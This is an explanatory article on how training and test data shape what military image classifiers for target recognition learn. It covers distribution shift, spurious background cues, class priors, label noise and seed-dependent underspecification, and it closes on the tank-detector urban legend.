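# How Training and Test Data Determine What Military Image Classifiers Learn and How Far They Can Be Trusted

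## Supervised learning in military vision systems

Supervised learning is a way of building software from worked examples. People collect inputs and attach the right answer, called a *label*, to each. A label might be "T-72" or a box drawn round a vehicle. A computer then adjusts the numbers inside a program, called *parameters*, until the program's answers match the labels. After training, the parameters determine what the program outputs for any image.

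Most military software for finding tanks, launchers and ships in images is built this way. It is traditionally called *automatic target recognition* (ATR), a term for software that detects and classifies military objects in sensor data. The A stands for "aided" when a person confirms the result. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes in its position paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* that the same type of software could advise the people who choose targets or could control a weapon directly. Militaries already often use AI-based decision support to help identify people and objects, according to HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague.

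Current systems under test include RT-DETR, a publicly available object detector, and SARATR-X, a research model for radar images. RT-DETR had the best overall score of the eight detector families that *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) compared on footage of military vehicles from STORE, a European Defence Fund project. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists SARATR-X among the latest milestones in its field.

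### One vehicle, from sensor to operator

When a drone films a T-72 tank at the edge of a wood with an ordinary daylight camera, the camera records red, green and blue brightness values for each pixel. Liezenga and colleagues used images of 640 by 640 pixels, so one colour frame consists of 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 numbers. The classifier receives only these numbers, without a map or any information about whose army is in the area.

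Other sensors record different quantities in the grid. An infrared camera measures heat radiation, which makes it useful at night, but its images contain no colour. Arthur Holland Michel, who studies military technology, points out in Just Security that this matters whenever colour distinguishes a civilian object from a military one. Satellite cameras cover far more ground, so each object occupies fewer pixels. At half a metre per pixel, a hull seven metres long spans 14 pixels.

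In *synthetic aperture radar* (SAR), a moving aircraft or satellite sends out radar pulses and combines the echoes into an image of the ground, by day or night and through cloud. Seasat-A, launched in 1978, was the first satellite to do so. Unlike a photograph, a SAR image has a grainy texture called speckle and distorted shapes, and the brightness of a spot depends on how the object there scatters microwaves. Zhou and colleagues warn that ordinary computer vision methods do not always work on SAR images without adaptation.

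Whatever the sensor, the numbers next go into a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums (replacing negative ones with zero, for instance) and hands the results to the next layer. At the end of a classifier stands one raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ on a fixed list. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

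$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and raw scores of 2 for "T-72", 1 for "T-62" and −1 for "BMP-2", the softmax outputs are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Real class lists are longer. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) uses the usual ten classes of MSTAR, a public collection of SAR images, including the T-72, the T-62, the BMP-2, a truck (the ZIL-131) and a bulldozer (the D7). The softmax divides a total of one among the listed classes, so the ten outputs add up to one even if the image shows something not on the list, such as a combine harvester.

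So far the network has done *classification*, which means naming the object in an image that somebody has already cropped around it. *Detection* means finding the objects first. A detector takes in a whole scene and returns any number of boxes, each with a class and a score. Radar systems have long done the two jobs in sequence. Zhou and colleagues describe the design that Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, proposed in 1993. A fast first pass discards empty ground, a more detailed check removes false alarms from natural clutter, and a classifier then names what remains. Zhou and colleagues count the first two steps as detection. Many camera-based detectors, including the YOLO family in the STORE test, do both jobs in a single network.

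The developers then set a threshold, and the operator sees only detections that score above it. The T-72 with its score of 0.705 appears on the operator's screen if the threshold is 0.6 but not if it is 0.8. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more vehicles. Somebody has to decide which error is worse, because nothing in the network determines this.

The operator sees a box, a name and perhaps a percentage. A score such as "70 per cent T-72" is easy to misread as a statement about the vehicle. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an ICRC report on computers in military decision-making, Holland Michel describes such a score as the degree to which something matches previously observed patterns, and an imperfect guide to whether the answer is true in the case at hand. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) note in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and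 its implications for high-consequence AI* that these models output the likeliest answer *given their training data*, so their mistakes can look nonsensical to a person and still follow from the method. An operator who expects the software to make the same mistakes as a tired colleague will watch for the wrong errors.

### Examples in place of a specification

A lot of older military software runs on written rules. In Just Security, Holland Michel gives the example of a system that marks anything moving towards the user at more than 300 knots as a potential threat. Anyone can read this rule, argue about it and change the number. It may be a poor rule, since airliners often fly faster than 300 knots and sometimes towards a military base.

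The description "tracked hull, turret, long gun" is good enough for a person to recognize a tank, although it also fits the 2S1 and 2S3, self-propelled howitzers that the STORE partners included in their recordings. The bigger problem is that none of those words refers to anything in the input, which consists of 1.2 million brightness values. A programmer would have to specify which arrangements of values count as a turret from above, from the side, in shadow, behind a birch tree, or with the barrel pointing at the lens so that it appears as a dot.

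People have tried large rule systems on easier problems. Richbourg (2018), in *Deep Learning*, a paper from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, describes XCON, a 1980s program that checked the configuration of computer orders. After seven years, it had more than 6,200 rules and had become extremely difficult to change. XCON's problem was easier because its input, order forms, already came in meaningful units.

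*Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, describes supervised learning as suited to tasks where coding a function by hand is unfeasible but gathering examples of the desired behaviour is easy enough, and its first illustration is object recognition. Examples of military objects can be harder to gather. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 news report, observes that pictures of pedestrians from many angles are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Richbourg calls the defence world a poster child for "tiny data" and asks how many images of stealth aircraft were available before those aircraft went into use.

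The training examples do the job that a specification does elsewhere in engineering. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the training data and the settings of the learning process as the source of most and possibly all of a learned component's low-level functional requirements. A tester who wants to know what the software is supposed to count as a T-72 will find no written definition, and the closest substitute is the set of training images.

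People still specify some parts of a classifier in words. A *high-level assumption* is a choice that people make before training, such as which classes exist or what counts as an error. A *low-level assumption* is a regularity in the training data that the learned parameters encode as if it held everywhere. The STORE test contains a clear example of each.

The high-level choice is the class list. Liezenga and colleagues wanted to test detectors that had learned from civilian images, so they merged tanks, howitzers, armoured personnel carriers, vans and cars into one class, "vehicle". Under this scheme, even a perfect detector cannot tell a T-72 from a delivery van, and they say a human operator would have to assess the threat. Their paper also shows that the meaning of "vehicle" varied between detectors. For detectors trained only on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it included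 bicycles, boats and aeroplanes. For detectors trained further on VisDrone, drone footage of Chinese cities and suburbs, it covered only cars, vans, trucks and buses.

In the low-level case, the detectors' boxes sometimes left out a tank's gun barrel, although the people who labelled the STORE footage had drawn their boxes round the whole tank. VisDrone contains no tanks, so no example in it taught the detectors to treat a long thin protrusion as part of a vehicle, and nobody chose to exclude barrels. Liezenga and colleagues noticed the omission by comparing the boxes with the labels, and they doubt that it matters much to a soldier who mainly needs to know that a vehicle is there.

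Holland Michel goes further in his report for the ICRC and describes each of a model's millions of parameters as an "assumption" about the meaning of what the sensor recorded. This is slightly imprecise, because a single parameter on its own means nothing that a person could state, and an assumption such as "vehicles end at the hull" is the joint effect of a great many parameters. He is still largely right about the practical consequence, which is that a commander can read the high-level assumptions off a class list, but someone has to run images through the network and examine the output to find the low-level ones.

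### Training, validation and test sets

Developers divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use the *training set* to adjust the model's parameters and the *validation set* to choose between versions of the model, such as its states at different points in training. They keep the *test set* out of both steps and use it at the end to estimate the finished model's error on unseen data, which is the purpose that *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) gives for it.

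Developers need a separate test set because scores on the training and validation sets can overstate how well a model will do on new images. A model can do well on its training examples by reproducing their accidental details. The same thing happens more mildly with the validation set. If developers try fifty versions and keep the one with the best validation score, that version is probably good, but luck has probably also raised its score a bit.

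In the STORE study, Liezenga and colleagues further trained the models on the official training portion of VisDrone and used its official validation portion to select the best checkpoint of each model. They then tested the models on 3,316 frames from 80 STORE videos, in which people had labeled 5,414 persons and 5,269 vehicles. Only consortium members have access to that footage, so developers of public models could not have trained on it. This is hard to guarantee for collections scraped from the web.

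Often only one dataset is available, and *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the common practice of splitting it at random into training and test sets. The MSTAR dataset instead has a fixed split, with 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal for training and 3,203 taken at 15 degrees for testing.

### The same-distribution condition

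All of this rests on one condition. Call the image $x$ and its label $y$. The *distribution* $p(x, y)$ is the relative frequency with which each kind of image and label occurs in a given setting: how often a T-72 in snow, how often an empty field, how often a bus. The condition is that every example, whether in the training set, in the test set or in future use, is an independent draw from the same distribution:

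$$(x_i, y_i) \sim p(x, y) \quad \text{independently, for every } i$$

Statisticians abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. "Independent" means that one draw gives no information about the next. Video frames are not independent, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing, so the 3,316 STORE frames provide less information than 3,316 separate sightings would. "Identically distributed" means that the frequencies stay the same from one draw to the next. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a paper on certifying machine learning, divides this second requirement into a stable distribution of inputs and a stable relation between each input and its correct label. Snow changes the distribution of inputs. If the labels record which side a target is on, a new uniform or a captured tank used by its captors can change the relation, because the same pixels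 now need a different label.

If the test images are a random sample of the images a classifier will process in use, its test score is a fair estimate of its score in use. Otherwise, the score is a fair estimate only for the population the test images came from. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets does not ensure such a sample, because it makes the two sets resemble each other without making either resemble images from a battlefield.

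No real application has training data distributed exactly like the data it meets in use, but that alone is no reason to abandon supervised learning. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* gives the example of a program trained to recognise car models from images collected in Italy, which may work well in Rome or Milan but badly in Tokyo. The effect depends on how large the difference is and whether it involves anything the model's parameters depend on. The book advises developers to keep checking for such differences throughout the model's life, because the cars on the road change.

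War increases the differences between training data and field conditions and makes them harder to check. Colijn and Podar note that the environment in which a system was trained changes as a conflict goes on, and that uniforms and legal definitions can change too. New data to measure these changes may not exist. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which discusses defence, accepts that testing can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

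The other difficulty is deliberate deception by the opponent. In its comments on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC expects enemy forces to behave in deceptive ways that quickly make training data obsolete, and in a separate set of answers on military AI it calls these systems particularly vulnerable when someone is trying to fool them. This is worse than ordinary drift, because changes such as the arrival of winter don't target a detector's weaknesses. If a tank crew tries out camouflage on a captured drone and discovers that a certain arrangement of netting and branches prevents detection, other crews have every reason to copy it, and the images that the detector handles worst become the most common.

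## How a training set becomes a network's parameters

Training repeats one small calculation thousands of times, changing the parameters to reduce the network's errors on the training images. Classifiers usually measure error with the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the softmax output for the labelled class. The T-72 image above had outputs of 0.705 for "T-72" and 0.035 for "BMP-2". If the label is "T-72", the loss is 0.35. If someone had labelled the same image "BMP-2", the loss would be 3.35, because the loss is high when the network confidently predicts a class other than the label.

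The training objective is the average loss over all the examples:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $n$ for the number of training examples, $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the $i$-th image and its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the network's outputs on that image, and $\ell$ for the loss on one example. Each image's loss has weight $1/n$ in the average. If one per cent of the training images show vehicles in snow, those images supply one per cent of the terms, regardless of how important winter operations are. Anything missing from the training set has no effect on the average.

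To lower the average, the computer takes a gradient step:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

The index $t$ counts the steps. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta_t)$ has one entry per parameter, giving the rate at which the average loss changes as that parameter alone increases. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the move. Developers usually estimate the gradient from a small batch of images to save time. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, trained on MSTAR radar images for 300 passes through the data, with batches of 16 and an initial learning rate of 0.02.

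### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a classifier must label each image "tank" (+1) or "no tank" (−1) from only two cues. Vehicle shape, $x_s$, is +1 if the object looks like a tank and −1 if it doesn't. Background, $x_b$, is +1 for forest and −1 for open field. In the training set, shape agrees with the label in 90 per cent of the images, because branches sometimes hide a tank's turret and a truck's load sometimes looks like one. Background agrees in 100 per cent, because the photographers happened to find all their tanks in the forest and everything else in fields.

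The classifier has two parameters, the weights $w_s$ and $w_b$. It computes the score $w_s x_s + w_b x_b$ and answers "tank" if the score is positive. If the label $y$ is +1 for "tank" and −1 for the other class, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-y(w_s x_s+w_b x_b)})$. Fitting the weights with this loss is called logistic regression.

Both weights start at zero, where the average loss is 0.693. At that point, the gradient for each weight is minus one half of the average product of cue and label. For shape, the product is +1 in 90 per cent of the images and −1 in 10 per cent. For background, it is always +1. One step at learning rate 1 gives

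$$w_s=\tfrac12(0.9-0.1)=0.4,\qquad w_b=\tfrac12(1.0)=0.5$$

The step lowers the average loss to 0.371, as intended. But when the two cues disagree, background counts for 0.5 and shape for only 0.4, so the classifier always gives the label that background indicates, and shape affects only the size of the score. The classifier is 100 per cent accurate on data like the training set, including any test set that developers split off at random. In a place where background is unrelated to the label, it is 50 per cent accurate, no better than guessing. A rule that used shape alone would be 90 per cent accurate in both places, but a developer who chose between the two rules by test score would reject it.

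More training makes this worse. The second step brings the shape weight to about 0.61 and the background weight to about 0.81, so the shape weight drops from 80 to 76 per cent of the background weight. After a thousand steps, the weights are roughly 1.1 for shape and 6.4 for background.

This happens because an image pushes on the weights less as its *margin* $m$, the score multiplied by the label, grows. The push is $1/(1+e^{m})$. Images on which both cues are right soon have a large margin, and their push fades exponentially. The 10 per cent on which shape misleads have a smaller margin, $w_b-w_s$, so their push fades more slowly and eventually balances the push of the other 90 per cent on the shape weight. The shape weight then levels off near 1.1, but the background weight never stops growing because both groups push it upwards.

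Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result. It concerns classifiers that add up weighted cues, as this one does, and data that some choice of weights can separate without error. On such data, gradient descent produces weights of the form

$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ is the shortest set of weights that gives every training image a margin of at least 1, and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that becomes negligible beside the first term. In the example, the conditions are $w_b+w_s\ge1$ and $w_b-w_s\ge1$, and the shortest solution is $w_s=0$, $w_b=1$. This is the background alone. The weights turn towards it very slowly, at a rate of about $1/\log t$, while the loss itself falls like $1/t$.

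The network's confidence in its wrong answers grows much faster than the direction changes. For a tank standing in an open field, the network assigns "no tank" a probability of 52.5 per cent after one step and 99.5 per cent after a thousand.

The theorem covers linear classifiers and, under restrictions, a single layer of a deep network. Soudry and colleagues point out that a different training algorithm, such as Adam, leads to a different limit. The example also assumes that background agrees perfectly with the label, but the problem would remain without that assumption. If background agreed with the label in 95 per cent of the images and the two cues erred independently, the weights would settle at about 2.2 for shape and 2.9 for background, so the classifier would still follow background when the two disagreed. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) describes the general pattern,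 in which a classifier relies on a cue that predicts the label for most of the training data and then fails on the minority where the relation is reversed.

The classifier comes to rely more on shape than on background once shape agrees with the label more often. A developer can therefore change the classifier's behaviour without changing its code, by adding enough pictures of tanks in fields and trucks in forests. The example shows that a network can depend on backgrounds even when the training method has no fault, but how strongly real networks do so has to be measured.

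### The class list

The class list determines which differences between images affect the loss. With the ten MSTAR classes, the loss falls when the right class's score rises relative to the other nine scores. No term in the loss depends on how a T-72 differs from a tractor, so any ability to tell them apart is accidental.

The softmax hides the problem from the operator because its outputs depend only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of 2, 1 and −1 produce the same outputs as scores of −8, −9 and −11. If a tractor produced low raw scores for every class, the operator could still see "T-72, 70.5 per cent". *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) criticises radar classifiers for this, because training with a softmax assumes that developers know all the categories in advance.

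One remedy is to reject any answer with a low score. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) offers some support for this, since it finds that unknown objects tend to receive lower softmax outputs, but it also warns that networks confidently assign unknown objects to known classes. A threshold misses the unknown objects that score highly. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) adds that the range of possible unknown objects is so large that methods have trouble covering it. Adding an eleventh class called "other" helps, but the network learns that class only from the tractors, buses and other examples somebody collected, so it may still misclassify kinds of objects that are missing from the collection.

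### Class frequencies

The proportions of the classes leave a trace that developers can write down exactly. For an image $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(\text{tank}\mid x)}{p(\text{no tank}\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{tank})}{p(x\mid\text{no tank})}+\log\frac{p(\text{tank})}{p(\text{no tank})}$$

The left side is the *log-odds* that the image shows a tank. The first term on the right compares how often tanks and other objects produce an image like this one. The second term depends only on how common tanks are. Training merges the two terms into a single score, so the frequency of tanks in the training set becomes part of the parameters.

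If tanks and other objects are equally common in the training set, the second term is zero. In a place with one tank for every 99 other objects, it should be $\log(1/99)$, or about −4.6. For the same image and parameters, a score of 3, which meant a 95 per cent probability of a tank in training, should become −1.6, or 17 per cent. Without this correction, the classifier will produce many false alarms wherever targets are rare.

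For any number of classes, the correction subtracts the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its raw score $z_k$ and adds the logarithm of its frequency in the place of use:

$$z_k^{\text{use}}=z_k-\log p_{\text{train}}(k)+\log p_{\text{use}}(k)$$

Training frequencies can be arbitrary. The MSTAR training set used by Fu and colleagues contains 299 images of the D7 bulldozer and 232 of the T-72, which gives the bulldozer a small built-in advantage of 0.25 in log-odds. This ratio reflects how many images the collectors took and has nothing to do with how many of each vehicle an army fields.

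The formula takes little computation, but it is easy to misapply. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) stresses that it gives unbiased results only if the network's outputs match the true probabilities in the training data, a property called *calibration*. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) deals with networks whose outputs imply different class frequencies from those of the training set. Its method estimates the implied frequencies from the network's average output and corrects for those instead. On two photograph collections with very uneven class sizes, this raised the accuracy of ten earlier results by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points.

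The formula also requires the images within each class to look the same in training and in use, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out. It can correct for tanks being rarer in use than in training, but not for their being under netting if the training images showed them uncovered.

Someone must also know how common each class is where the classifier will be used, and in a war the opponent strongly influences how many tanks are in a given sector. A developer without that information can apply the subtraction alone. According to the derivation in *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023), the resulting scores treat all classes as equally common. This removes the effect of the training frequencies, but the percentages the operator sees are still wrong for the area.

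### Viewpoint, resolution and individual vehicles

There is no such formula for viewpoint, because a change in viewpoint changes the images themselves. On flat ground, a tank 2.2 metres high casts a radar shadow about 7.2 metres long at the 17-degree angle of the MSTAR training images, but only 2.2 metres long at 45 degrees. Every tank in that training set has a long shadow, so learning the shadow as part of the tank does not increase the training loss.

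Fu and colleagues trained networks on images taken at 17 degrees and tested them on three vehicle types at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Accuracy tended to fall as the gap between training and test angles grew, and it fell further when more of the training labels were wrong. The decline is not always large. In a separate test with four vehicle types at 30 degrees, a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy still classified 91.4 per cent of images correctly, even though Fu and colleagues had deliberately falsified a fifth of its training labels.

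Accuracy fell further when the test vehicles were not the ones used in training. The training set contained one T-72, serial number 132, and one BMP-2, while the test images showed five other T-72s and two other BMP-2s. With 30 per cent of the training labels wrong, a network trained in the ordinary way chose correctly between four types 58.2 per cent of the time. A method that Fu and colleagues designed for false labels reached 81.6 per cent on the same data. The false labels account for some of the loss, but the experiment does not separate their effect from that of changing the vehicles. Still, a network trained on only one T-72 has little basis for distinguishing the features of the type from that tank's own fittings and damage.

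Zhou and colleagues write that a good radar recogniser should cope with differences in resolution and radar frequency band, among other conditions. Resolution matters because a network's filters have a fixed size in pixels. If each pixel covers a quarter of a metre instead of half a metre, a turret spans twice as many pixels, and a filter that used to fit the turret covers only part of it.

Results on everyday photographs indicate how large the effect can be. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on the ImageNet photographs, classified 75.9 per cent of the normal test images correctly but only 19.7 per cent after heavy pixelation. That is a severe test, and a person would also find some of the pixelated images difficult.

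### Wrong labels

The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's outputs equal the frequencies of the labels. If annotators label 40 per cent of T-62s as "T-72", the best possible outputs for an image of a T-62 are 0.6 for "T-62" and 0.4 for "T-72", so the correct label still gets the higher score. If they mislabel 60 per cent this way, minimising the loss makes the network give "T-72" the higher score.

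Random labelling mistakes do less harm in theory. If 40 per cent of the labels are wrong but spread evenly over nine other classes, each wrong class gets about 4.4 per cent of the labels, and the correct class still has by far the most, at 60 per cent.

Label errors do more harm in practice than in theory. Fu and colleagues changed known fractions of the MSTAR training labels, left the test labels unchanged and measured the accuracy of ordinary cross-entropy training. Accuracy was 86.4 per cent with random errors in 20 per cent of the labels, 77.9 per cent with errors in 40 per cent, and 29.1 per cent with errors in 80 per cent. When they instead swapped labels between similar vehicles, such as the T-62 and the T-72, accuracy was 94.5 per cent with 20 per cent of the labels swapped and 76.9 per cent with 40 per cent swapped.

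The network had only 2,747 training images and enough parameters to memorise individual false labels. The parameter changes that reproduced those labels also affected its answers to new images. An ideal learner with unlimited images would have been unaffected by any of these error rates. At an error rate of 20 per cent, swaps did less harm than random errors, probably because each swap disturbs the boundary between only two classes. At 40 per cent, swaps were no less harmful than random errors.

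Developers can undo part of the damage from wrong labels. Networks learn correctly labelled images sooner, so an image whose loss stays high may be mislabelled. Fu and colleagues trained two networks side by side, had each use loss to sort the training images for the other, and replaced the suspect labels with the networks' joint predictions. With 40 per cent of labels wrong, this raised accuracy to 98.1 per cent for random errors and 90.7 per cent for swaps.

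Systematic labelling errors are harder to find because they resemble a real pattern. If every T-62 in the collection is labelled "T-72", no image contradicts the mistake, so the loss on those images does not stay high. If the same people labelled the test set with the same error, the network's wrong answers are scored as correct.

Wrong labels can also strengthen the dependence on misleading cues. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues tested this with satellite images of 30 kinds of object. They arranged the training data so that the region of the world was correlated with the label, falsified labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks. Networks that do better on data like the training set usually also do better on other data, but this trend was reversed among the networks that had fitted every training label, including the false ones.

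Their explanation is that a network can reproduce a false label only by using irrelevant details of the image. Each memorised mistake leaves some weight on such details, which change from place to place. In a simplified linear model, they found that collecting more data with the same error rate improved the score on familiar data and lowered it elsewhere. A false-label probability of 0.5 is extreme, and in a companion experiment with coloured digits the reversal appeared only at the higher error rates. The normal relation between the two scores survived in a weaker form when training stopped before the networks had fitted all the false labels, so stopping early is an easy precaution for a developer with doubtful labels.

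### Equal scores, different networks

The dataset often only partly determines which network training produces. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

The two-cue example produces this effect if shape, like background, agrees with the label in 100 per cent of the images. Every training image then raises both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If the weights start at 0.1 for shape and 0 for background, the shape weight stays 0.1 larger however long training lasts, and if the starting values are swapped, the background weight stays larger. The two resulting classifiers give identical scores to every training image and to every image in a test set of the same kind. On images where background is unrelated to the label,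 the classifier with the larger shape weight gets 100 per cent right and the other gets 50 per cent.

Developers start real networks from random numbers, and a *seed* determines which ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on roughly 300 million photographs, and made 30 copies that differed only in the seed used for the final stage of training. They tested every copy on normal images, artificially degraded images and ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings.

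| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on normal ones. Scores on normal images did not reliably predict which copies would score best on pixelated ones.

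A medical example in the same paper is closer to the military problem of a new sensor. Ten networks for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. Their results varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable percentages for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their percentages clearly differed for the fifth.

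Some of the variation between copies on any test set is luck, because a finite set of images happens to suit some copies better than others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found a way to subtract this luck and applied it to 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The true standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.034 percentage points on images like the training set. It rose to 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects, enough for about one pair in every 50 copies to differ by more than a point. Jordan also showed that choosing the copy with the best test score is futile under normal conditions. In a large experiment on small photographs, the copies that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

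The spread can be far larger. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech recognition, compared six copies of a model that differed only in their random seed. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on familiar recordings but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection.

This variation also affects claims that one model is better than another. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated comparisons of medical image networks in which the seed alone shifted results by about one percentage point. A measured advantage of one point was likely to be spurious however large the test set was, and a confident claim needed an advantage of more than three points. They estimated seed variation from datasets of a few hundred images and expect it to be smaller for large datasets.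 MSTAR, with a few thousand images, lies in between. If a new radar classifier beats its predecessor by half a point on MSTAR after a single training run each, that is weak evidence that it is better.

None of these experiments used military images, so the size of the effect in a tank detector is unknown, but the two-cue example shows how easily it can arise. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this effect from the case in which the training data favour the wrong cue. If shape matches the label in 90 per cent of training images and background matches it in all of them, every well-trained copy of the network will rely on background, and retraining on the same data will not help. If the data favour neither cue, some copies may rely on shape, but developers can identify them only with test images in which the cues disagree.

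### Assumptions from outside the training set

Training data alone cannot determine what a system learns, as the machine learning blog Caches to Caches argues. Ten points that lie close to a line fit both a line and a curve that swings wildly between the points, so the learning method needs extra assumptions to select one. For image networks, most of these assumptions come from the architecture, pretraining and augmentation.

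The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers. Many image networks are *convolutional*, meaning they apply the same small filters to every patch of the image. This builds in the assumption that a road wheel looks the same anywhere in the image, so developers do not need examples of tanks in every part of it. They still need examples of tanks seen from above or covered in snow, because convolution does not account for those differences.

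Radar specialists can also give networks physical information about their targets. Fu and colleagues fed their networks a list of the points on each vehicle that reflect radar most strongly, because these points change less with angle and resolution than the image does. With 40 per cent of the training labels swapped between similar vehicles, adding this list to the existing method DivideMix raised accuracy from 76.7 to 84.2 per cent, but adding it to another method, UNICON, lowered accuracy from 82.6 to 80.7 per cent.

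*Pretraining* means training a network on a large general collection before training it on labelled examples for the actual task. In the table above, BiT is far better than ResNet-50 on every kind of degraded image. Its larger size may explain part of the difference, and the copies still differed from one another. For radar, *SARATR-X* (2024) describes pretraining in which the network fills in hidden parts of unlabelled images. In its comparison of earlier methods, four published between 2021 and 2023 were given one labelled image for each of ten vehicle types. Their accuracy ranged from 42.6 to 80.7 per cent, which shows how much can depend on things other than labels.

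These results come from test conditions close to those of training, so they show that pretraining reduces the need for labelled images, but not that the classifiers will work in new conditions. Pretraining itself also needs a lot of data. A predecessor of SARATR-X began to fit accidental details after 400 passes through 94,776 radar images, and *SARATR-X* reports that the noise and low resolution of radar images make this problem worse.

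*Augmentation* means altering training images while keeping their labels. Someone who flips a photograph of a truck and keeps the label "truck" is assuming that left and right do not matter to what a truck is. Jordan trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using random flips, shifts of two pixels and masked-out squares. Accuracy averaged 94.4 per cent with augmentation and about 87.5 per cent without it. Removing 80 per cent of the training images while keeping augmentation lowered accuracy by about the same amount. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the result does not show how much augmentation helps in a new place.

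In the two-cue example, augmentation can fully solve the problem. If developers cut out the vehicles and paste them onto random backgrounds, the background matches the label only half the time. The first gradient step then gives weights of 0.4 for shape and 0 for background, and the classifier is 90 per cent accurate whatever the background. This works because the developers already suspected the background and could separate it from the vehicle. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) applies the idea to networks that learn from simulated radar images. It randomises the vehicle's radar signature, the surrounding clutter and the noise, on the assumption that these cause most of the difference between simulated and measured images. If the difference has other causes, the randomisation does not address it.

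Augmentation can also produce unrealistic images. Radar shadows always fall away from the radar, so flipping a radar image in the wrong direction produces a scene that no sensor could record. Some augmentations carried over from photography are useless for radar. Fu and colleagues list random changes in colour saturation among their augmentations, although a radar amplitude image has no colour to change.

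Architecture, pretraining and augmentation can replace a large share of the labelled examples when someone can correctly describe and reproduce the missing variation, such as changes in position, brightness or a known set of backgrounds. They do not supply the appearance of a launcher that nobody has photographed or the number of tanks in a sector. Developers need observations for those, or a simulation good enough to replace the observations.

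## Whether the network recognises the vehicle or the background

Teachers of machine learning often tell a story about a US Army tank detector. Researchers train a neural network on photographs of a forest, half of them with tanks among the trees. The network correctly sorts the photographs they held back from training, but does no better than chance on a new set. The photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

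The tank experiment probably never happened. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992, and they differ in almost every detail. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, wrote that the tanks were photographed in sunshine, while later writers said it was cloudy. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, attributed the result to two rolls of film that had been developed differently. In other versions, the network relies on the time of day, or some of the tanks are plywood. None of the versions leads back to a report of the experiment.

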